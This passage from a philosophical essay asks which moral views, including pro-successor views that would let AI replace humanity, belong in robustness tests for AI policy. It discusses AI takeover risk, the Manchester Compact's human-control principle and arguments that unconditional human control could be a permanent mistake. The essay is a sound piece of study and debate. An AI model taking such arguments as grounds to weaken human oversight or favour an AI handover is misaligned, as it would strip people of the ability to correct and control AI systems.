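On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal, calling for countries to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. One of the compact's four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The government's AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them,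 and he was not answering Page or Sutton.

Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This fits badly with the principle that humans must "always" keep control. Voters might one day elect a government that wanted to hand some decisions to AI systems with a long record of good judgement, and the principle would forbid this, however many people supported it. The principle is therefore stricter than the consent argument, which allows a handover that people have agreed to.

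Burnham may not have meant the word so literally. In the parliamentary exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he presented his principles as the start of a conversation and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. An agreement among G20 governments would not amount to everyone's consent either, but the elected ones have a much better claim to speak for the people at risk than the founder of a technology company.

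### A private aid to judgement

The first premise applies to a test that guides action affecting everyone, but many robustness tests guide personal decisions, such as where a donor sends her savings or which career a student chooses. The donor and the student have no authority over other people, and they want to find out what they themselves ought to do. For that purpose, it would be a mistake to leave out a view because others could never accept it, just as it would be a mistake for a doctor to rule out a diagnosis because the patient would refuse to believe it.

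Rawls would agree that these people need not confine themselves to public reasons. His restrictions apply to judges, government officials and candidates for office when they discuss basic political questions, not to universities, churches, scientific societies or the press. They therefore do not cover a philosopher who publishes a robustness test or a charity that uses one.

A government body that used a robustness test to decide which precautions AI companies must take would be much closer to that forum. Large foundations are harder to place, because nobody has to obey them but their grants may change everyone's risk of death. A foundation could consult any view it liked while still requiring that its decisions be defensible to the people at risk. It could then turn down alignment research because the work was poor or pandemics were more urgent, but not merely because the any-successor view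 might be true.

### Costs that nobody agreed to

A pause in AI development also affects people who have not consented to it. Barnett's worry about the people who would die waiting for better medicine is partly about consent, since nobody would have asked them.

Suppose a woman has an illness that will kill her within five years. Fast AI development would give her a 30% chance of a cure and a long life, even allowing for the danger of a takeover, while a pause would give her no chance. A healthy young man would face a 10% risk of dying in a takeover if development continued, and no such risk during a pause. If nobody may impose a serious burden on someone who objects, she can veto the pause and he can veto continued development, so both options are ruled out. Comparing their burdens, as Scanlon recommends, would give an answer, but it might count against a pause, because the woman has more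 to lose from a pause than the man has to lose from continued development.

Someone who favours a pause could reply that a takeover would kill the man, whereas the pause would only deny the woman a cure that doesn't exist yet. This distinction is respectable, and the second premise relies on it by covering only views that permit ending people's lives. But total utilitarians deny that killing is worse in itself than failing to save. An admission rule based on the distinction would therefore favour one side of a long-standing dispute among the views it is used to choose between.

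### Theories that would sacrifice the unwilling

Total utilitarianism fails the second premise too, since it would accept a violent takeover that raised total wellbeing enough. Sen and Williams object to utilitarianism partly because it treats a person as a place where wellbeing is located. They say that people count as individuals in it no more than individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. Someone who finds this objection decisive may be glad to exclude the theory, but most longtermists would not be, because it gives them one of their strongest reasons to care about extinction.

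Harsanyi's own theory comes closer to passing. He is a rule utilitarian, so he looks for the general rules that would do the most good if people knew them and utilitarians followed them. If everyone knew that the rules allowed breaking a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, nobody could rely on promises, and they would lose much of their use. The same reasoning counts against a rule that permitted killing people to make room for better beings. Everyone would live in fear of being killed, including the successors, who might later be replaced by still better beings.

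Yet Harsanyi allows that people may override rights in "some very rare and very special cases", and replacing eight billion people with Bostrom's 10²³ happy ones would almost certainly be one.

The premise also conflicts somewhat with ordinary morality. Many people who are not utilitarians think that a country fighting for its survival may conscript soldiers, some of whom will die against their will. Their view fails if views must respect everyone's actual consent. A defender of the premise can answer that conscripts benefit from living in a country that can defend itself, so they could reasonably accept a rule letting the state call up anyone fit to fight, whereas a violent takeover would give its victims nothing in return. This is a good answer, but it changes the premise to be about what people could reasonably accept rather than what they have agreed to.

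### Excluding verdicts instead of views

Both precedents suggest a less drastic rule. Harsanyi ignores a person's malicious preferences but counts the rest, and Rawls accepts a religion with otherworldly priorities so long as it respects other people's liberties. An evaluator could likewise include a moral theory but disregard any verdict that treats killing unwilling people as acceptable for the sake of something better. The evaluator would then still count total utilitarianism's verdicts in full on pandemics, dictatorship and most other subjects, and would disregard them only where they depended on weighing the successors' happiness against the deaths of the people they replaced.

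| Moral view | If the rule excludes whole views | If the rule excludes only verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any-successor | Out | In, but without its objection to preventing a violent takeover |
| Worthy-successor | Out if it permits killing, otherwise in | In, with the same limit |
| Voluntary-replacement | In | In |
| Handover | In, unless it permits killing | In, with the same limit |
| Total utilitarianism | Out | In, with the same limit |
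| Rights-based | In | In |

A wider rule against taking away people's control over their future without their agreement would also exclude a handover by force, but it would be harder to apply to a peaceful one. Rawls accepts majority voting because people can rarely if ever expect unanimity in politics. But voters can normally reverse a decision at a later election, whereas a permanent handover would bind everyone born afterwards. Those who voted against it, and all later generations, would have reason to object that an ordinary majority was not enough. The voluntary replacement Shiller describes avoids most of this difficulty, since each couple can decide for themselves whether to have human children.

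Under either rule, the any-successor view can no longer block alignment research that prevents a violent takeover, and the versions of the other three views that reject killing support the research. The narrower rule keeps total utilitarianism in the test, but it also lets an intervention pass without the support of every view consulted. An evaluator who uses it should list the verdicts she has disregarded, or readers will assume that all the views agreed.

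A permanent ban on advanced AI would still fail the moral robustness test, because neither rule justifies ignoring people who hope to hand over control by agreement or to have artificial descendants by choice.

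## Including the view out of humility

An evaluator who leaves pro-successor views out of a robustness test is relying on her own moral judgement or her society's. Many people in the past were just as confident in theirs and were terribly wrong.

### Past moral mistakes

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Williams means wrongs as serious as death or slavery, with roughly a million victims a year, for which many ordinary people share responsibility.

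Part of the evidence is that almost every known society has committed such wrongs, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams expects that the first generation to get everything right will have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

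The rest of the argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Someone who is 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is morally acceptable should be only about 46% sure that all of them are. There may also be victims whom almost nobody has thought of. In Williams's oddest example, the two halves of a human brain have separate minds, and one gives the other orders. The United States would then contain 300 million enslaved minds that no one has tried to help.

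Earlier generations denied full moral standing to slaves, women and foreigners, and their descendants were ashamed of them. People who want to include pro-successor views can argue that our own descendants, human or not, may be just as ashamed of those who refused to let AI inherit the world.

It is hard to use this general worry to support any particular view. The 46% figure starts from a 5% doubt about each practice, so it can't make anyone more doubtful about one of them, though the historical evidence can. Suppose that evidence persuades someone that there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 15 practices is catastrophic. If she spreads her doubt evenly, each practice has about a 14% chance of being catastrophic. But if she thinks there are 100 candidates, the chance for each falls to about 2%. She also can't learn from the history of Rome whether preferring a human future is more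 likely to be a mistake than the other 99.

The mistake could also be in the other direction. Williams points out that a society can go catastrophically wrong by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, and by fighting too many foreign wars or too few. He also suggests that people today may be neglecting their duty to later generations, even though their choices might determine whether humanity spreads to the stars or dies out in a natural disaster. So letting humanity end could be the unrecognised catastrophe.

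The widening of moral concern is a better argument for protecting AI systems than for letting them replace us. Abolition required slaveholders to stop owning people without requiring them to die out. If conscious AI systems are the next group to be wrongly dismissed, the precedent suggests giving them rights alongside humans. Alexander makes a related point in *Should The Future Be Human?*, where he asks whether it would have been racist for a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out the Native Americans, which would be a very strange use of the word.

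### The abolitionist and the supremacist

Most societies have also rejected many bad moral views. We remember the abolitionists because they were right, but we have forgotten most of the people whose views deserved rejection.

Imagine two men in a slave-trading port in 1750. One wants to free every slave. The other thinks ordinary morality is far too soft, and wants his own race to enslave or exterminate all the others. Both tell their neighbours that society's morals are badly mistaken, and the neighbours think both are mad. An evaluator who listened to every dissenter out of humility would have to listen to both men, and one who excluded whatever most people found outrageous would ignore both. To do better, she would need a way to tell them apart without knowing how later generations would judge them.

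She could have asked whether each man was applying a principle that his opponents already accepted. According to a Lumen Learning history course, young abolitionists before the American Civil War, such as William Lloyd Garrison, hoped to persuade slaveholders to free their slaves by appealing to their Christian conscience. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* says that it took no great moral insight to see that slavery was wrong. Nearly every religious and ethical tradition had called it "against nature" in some form, so its defenders had to invent reasons why particular groups were exceptions and should be slaves. The supremacist needs a much larger exception of the same sort.

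She could also have looked at the methods each man needed. Christian History Institute's *The Abolitionists* quotes a declaration in which the movement rejected armed resistance and promised "the destruction of error by the potency of truth". A supremacist can't rely on persuasion, because no people will agree to its own enslavement. Methods are an imperfect guide, though, because many abolitionists later changed their minds about using the power of government, and it took a war to end American slavery.

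The simplest check would have been to ask the people whose lives were at stake. Enslaved people wanted to be free, and the supremacist's intended victims would have wanted to be left alone. Asking educated people would have been less useful, because many of them defended slavery.

The table applies these checks to two of the pro-successor views.

| Check | Abolitionist | Supremacist | Any-successor | Voluntary-replacement |
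|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he apply a principle that opponents accept? | Yes | No, he makes an exception for his own race | No, if the view makes an exception to the rule against killing | Largely, in Shiller's version, which starts from duties to future generations |
| Could persuasion be enough? | In principle | No | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Do the people whose lives are at stake agree? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they choose it freely |

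The any-successor view looks more like the supremacist's than the abolitionist's, because it says that superior beings may displace inferior ones. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) asks by what standard humans are inferior, and why being superior would entitle anyone to take over the cosmos. He used to think that humanity was a stepping stone to machine life, and still finds the arguments for that view compelling enough to deserve a proper answer.

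Shapiro, writing about Faggella, goes too far when he says that the case for replacement also requires humanity to be unworthy and irredeemable. Shiller's argument does not depend on such contempt.

The same checks could one day count against humans. If people owned conscious AI systems, anyone who said that the rule against slavery did not cover silicon minds would be the one making an exception. The AI systems' lives would also be at stake, so someone ought to ask them what they wanted. Their answers might be hard to interpret, since developers would have trained them to talk in certain ways.

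### When a dissenter should change your mind

Humility towards one thoughtful opponent is easier to make precise than humility about a whole society. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed in the past, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

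The friends are what philosophers call epistemic peers. Under Adam Elga's definition, you count someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. You must judge this without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Someone who says "It's $43, so she must have slipped up" breaks this rule.

Elga defends the rule with an example in which you and a friend watch horse races. Suppose that whenever you disagreed about which horse had won, you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right and your friend was wrong. It would then follow, absurdly, that after enough disagreements you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though nobody had ever told you who won.

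Now suppose the friend in the restaurant says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can more or less ignore her, because you have compared her answer with the total, which is a very reliable check, and she probably hasn't. His reason isn't that her conclusion is extreme.

Being very confident is not enough by itself. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, in which players add up three numbers on their ticket to see whether they have won. You add up your friend's numbers and find that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. You were right to be extremely confident before she spoke, but your confidence should now drop sharply, because she is as good at addition as you are.

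A person who would let AI systems kill everybody is like the friend who says $450, because he seems to have skipped an obvious moral check. Shiller hasn't skipped it, since he rules out force and discusses at length what the world might lose if humanity disappeared. He is more like a friend who knows that $450 is far above the total you expected, but says that someone quietly ordered a very expensive bottle of wine. You may doubt that, but you ought to check whether anyone did.

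Moral disagreements are harder to judge because there is no agreed record of who was right before. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, Vavova (2014) compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. Ann's opinion should trouble you most, because your agreement on other questions gives you a reason to trust her. Once you set aside everything you and Clarisse disagree about, you have no grounds for thinking she is as likely as you to be right.

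This holds even if Clarisse's views are perfectly consistent. Vavova discusses an example from the philosopher Sharon Street in which aliens believe that they may kill us and repopulate the Earth with their own kind. This is close to the worst kind of AI takeover. We would have every reason to fear the aliens, but it isn't clear that their opinion should make us doubt our own.

One might object that you have no neutral reason to trust yourself over the aliens either. Vavova replies that you should revise your opinion when you have good independent reason to think the other side is as reliable as you are. If you had to revise it whenever you lacked independent proof that you were *more* reliable, you would have to give up all your beliefs when you met someone who disagreed with you about everything. In very deep disagreements, her theory doesn't require you to yield, but it also doesn't justify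 treating the other person as less reliable, so other considerations have to settle what you should believe.

An extreme conclusion is therefore a poor reason to deny that someone is your peer, though it may be a sign that you have too little in common to tell whether they are. A longtermist has much in common with Shiller, including a concern for future generations and for wellbeing, so his disagreement should carry some weight with her. She has much less in common with someone who values intelligence even if no one experiences anything.

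Some philosophers would ask her to revise her view less than Christensen would. In *Moral Evil Demons*, Wedgwood (2010) argues that people may reasonably trust their own moral intuitions more than other people's, because only their own can guide their reasoning directly. He still accepts that learning about a disagreement may be a reason to become less confident.

People who agree with you count as well. Suppose a longtermist has 1% credence in Shiller's conclusion and Shiller has 60%. If she considers him a peer and splits the difference, she ends up at about 30%. But if nine other peers independently reached 1%, the average of all eleven is only about 6%. That is enough to matter in a weighted test, but it doesn't justify a veto.

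### Antinatalists and other company

Some evaluators already include views that might welcome an empty planet. Antinatalists think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, usually because every life contains serious harm that the person could have been spared. If everyone agreed with them, humanity would die out. Suffering-focused views may also count against preventing some kinds of extinction, as Gloor found. An evaluator who includes these views needs a reason to exclude the view that humanity should make way for happier minds.

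She can't exclude the view for leading to extinction, because antinatalism does too. If she excludes views that permit killing, she rules out the any-successor view but not Shiller's. She can't say that no serious scholar defends it, since Shiller published his argument in an academic journal. She might require a moral view to be about how well someone's life goes, but Shiller's view meets that requirement, and the requirement would exclude the view that wilderness or knowledge is valuable for its own sake.

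A better candidate is the difference in power. Antinatalists can't stop other people from having children, but a few companies might be able to build AI successors against nearly everyone's wishes. That is an excellent reason to regulate the companies, but it isn't evidence that antinatalists are more likely to be right.

She could also borrow from Gloor, who asks suffering-focused people not to try to increase extinction risk. A funder looking for allies could include any view whose supporters accept a similar restraint. Faggella would qualify if he agreed not to help bring about an uncontrolled takeover. This rule seems fair among people who have to work together, but it includes views based on how their supporters behave, not on whether the views are true.

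The appeal to consistency has less force for the violent versions of the view. An antinatalist who tries to persuade people not to have children is comparable to Shiller, who would let people choose artificial children instead. An antinatalist who would painlessly kill everybody to prevent future suffering is comparable to someone who would accept a deadly takeover. Few evaluators would consult that antinatalist, so most can consistently exclude both. An evaluator could also be consistent by leaving out antinatalism altogether.

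Most antinatalists would presumably object to creating artificial minds that could suffer, for the same reason they object to having babies, so they are not natural allies of successionists.

### A test that assumes its answer

An evaluator who consults only views that oppose human extinction will find that preventing it is good on every view she consults. Her choice of views guarantees this result, so it is no evidence that preventing extinction is robustly good, just as a poll of only vegetarians is no evidence of broad support for not eating meat.

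The objection is correct if the evaluator chose views because they oppose extinction. But she may have had some other reason, and the remaining views may happen to agree. Christensen's rule about setting aside the disputed reasoning suggests that the evaluator should check by trying to explain why she excluded a view without mentioning what it implies about extinction. She could say, "It permits killing people who have not agreed to die," which would not exclude Shiller's view, on which extinction could be a good thing. "Nobody decent could want humanity to end" would fail the check because it relies on what the view implies about extinction.

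This is a problem for evaluators who exclude pro-successor views because the conclusion is so implausible. Someone who is very sure that humanity should continue may reasonably treat that confidence as evidence against Shiller's premises when forming her own view. But if she uses the same judgement to choose which views a test includes, the test can't make her any surer, and it shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already share her judgement.

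It would be unreasonable to demand an admission rule that begs no questions. Nobody can prove that the past is a guide to the future without assuming that it is, as Christensen notes in discussing Hume, yet it isn't irrational to expect the sun to rise. The rule that people should yield to disagreement has a similar problem, because philosophers disagree about it. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2010) concludes that people should give ground on many questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. An evaluator also has to begin with some assumptions, since she can't decide which views to consult by first consulting all of them.

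We can still learn about how to prevent extinction from a test limited to views that oppose it. These views might all support alignment research but disagree about a long pause, because some give more weight to the people who would die waiting for better medicine. A careful evaluator would then report that *if* extinction is bad, alignment research is a robustly good way to prevent it, without claiming to have shown that extinction is bad.

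### Keeping mistakes correctable

An evaluator who accepts these arguments and includes pro-successor views in the test still has to decide what to do while she is unsure whether those views are right.

The philosopher Stephen Napier, writing about abortion, euthanasia and risky medical research, argues that people should not act on beliefs that call for this kind of self-doubt when considering whether to harm or kill human beings. On this principle, someone who thinks that a pro-successor view *might* be true should not help AI systems kill anyone. Like the consent argument, the principle applies less to a funder who merely declines to pay for alignment research.

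Williams thinks it is better to help society discover its mistakes sooner, and to make sure it can change course, than to guard against each possible catastrophe separately. Separate protection takes a lot of resources, and guarding against one catastrophe may bring on its opposite. He rejects the idea that people should try to avoid doing wrong by affecting the world as little as possible, or even by letting themselves go extinct, because a society that did so would fail in its duties to make the world better and would never learn anything.

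Williams's example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to keep the southern states from leaving the Union. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they should have recognised that they might be wrong.

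A person who takes the replacement of humanity seriously can reason in the same way. If people keep humanity going and later decide that this was a mistake, they can still make way for AI, but if humanity dies out by mistake, no human will be left to correct it. The option value calculation gave a similar result by putting numbers on the possible futures, but someone who can't estimate those numbers can still see which mistake is easier to correct.

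AI successors might be able to recreate humans from stored DNA, so extinction may not be strictly permanent. But this would not bring back the eight billion people who had died, and it would happen only if the successors wanted it. Delay also does harm that nobody can undo, since the people who die in the meantime stay dead.

Williams's advice does not require humans to be the ones who discover society's mistakes, and Bentham's Bulldog could reply that AI systems would discover them faster. But people could use such systems as advisers without giving them the final decision. Alexander thinks building a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as building one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. Until someone has done that work, humility is a reason to keep humans around.

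### When human control is the permanent mistake

Human control could also become permanent, through dictatorship or habit. If AI systems can suffer, the results could be dreadful. There might eventually be far more of them than people, and they might have no way to object.

Slavery shows why being able to reverse a policy isn't enough. Americans abolished it, but that didn't help those who had already died as slaves. Similarly, if humans mistreated conscious AI systems for a century, stopping would not undo the suffering.

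People who benefit from an injustice also have a motive not to notice it. Williams observes that white Southerners were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. They were wrong to think this harm could outweigh the wrong of slavery. An economy that ran on AI labour would give nearly everyone a similar motive to believe that AI systems feel nothing.

This is a good argument against making human control unconditional. If taken literally, Burnham's principle that humans must "always" retain control would resemble the Corwin Amendment, because it would settle the status of AI minds before anyone knew whether they had interests of their own. The argument is much weaker as a case for allowing an uncontrolled takeover, which could be just as permanent. A takeover might also be bad for most AI minds, because the winning systems might treat other AI systems as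 tools, as humans would.

Williams recommends that legislators include sunset clauses, so that a law expires unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. That would be risky here, because if a law guaranteeing human control lapsed through inattention, people might never regain control. A safer rule would require a fresh decision every twenty years, say, and keep humans in charge until they agree on something else.

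The most direct way to avoid both mistakes is to wait until people better understand AI systems that might be conscious before creating large numbers of them. Until then, there would be no large population of artificial minds to enslave, and humanity would survive. The drawback is that any happy artificial minds, and any medicine they might invent, would come later.

If companies build such systems anyway, people can at least avoid becoming dependent on them. Williams complains that many American towns are so spread out that nobody could live there without a car. If people found a compelling moral reason to give up private cars, they would have to rebuild those towns almost completely. A country whose hospitals and farms could not run without AI labour would be in the same position if it discovered that its AI workers were persons.
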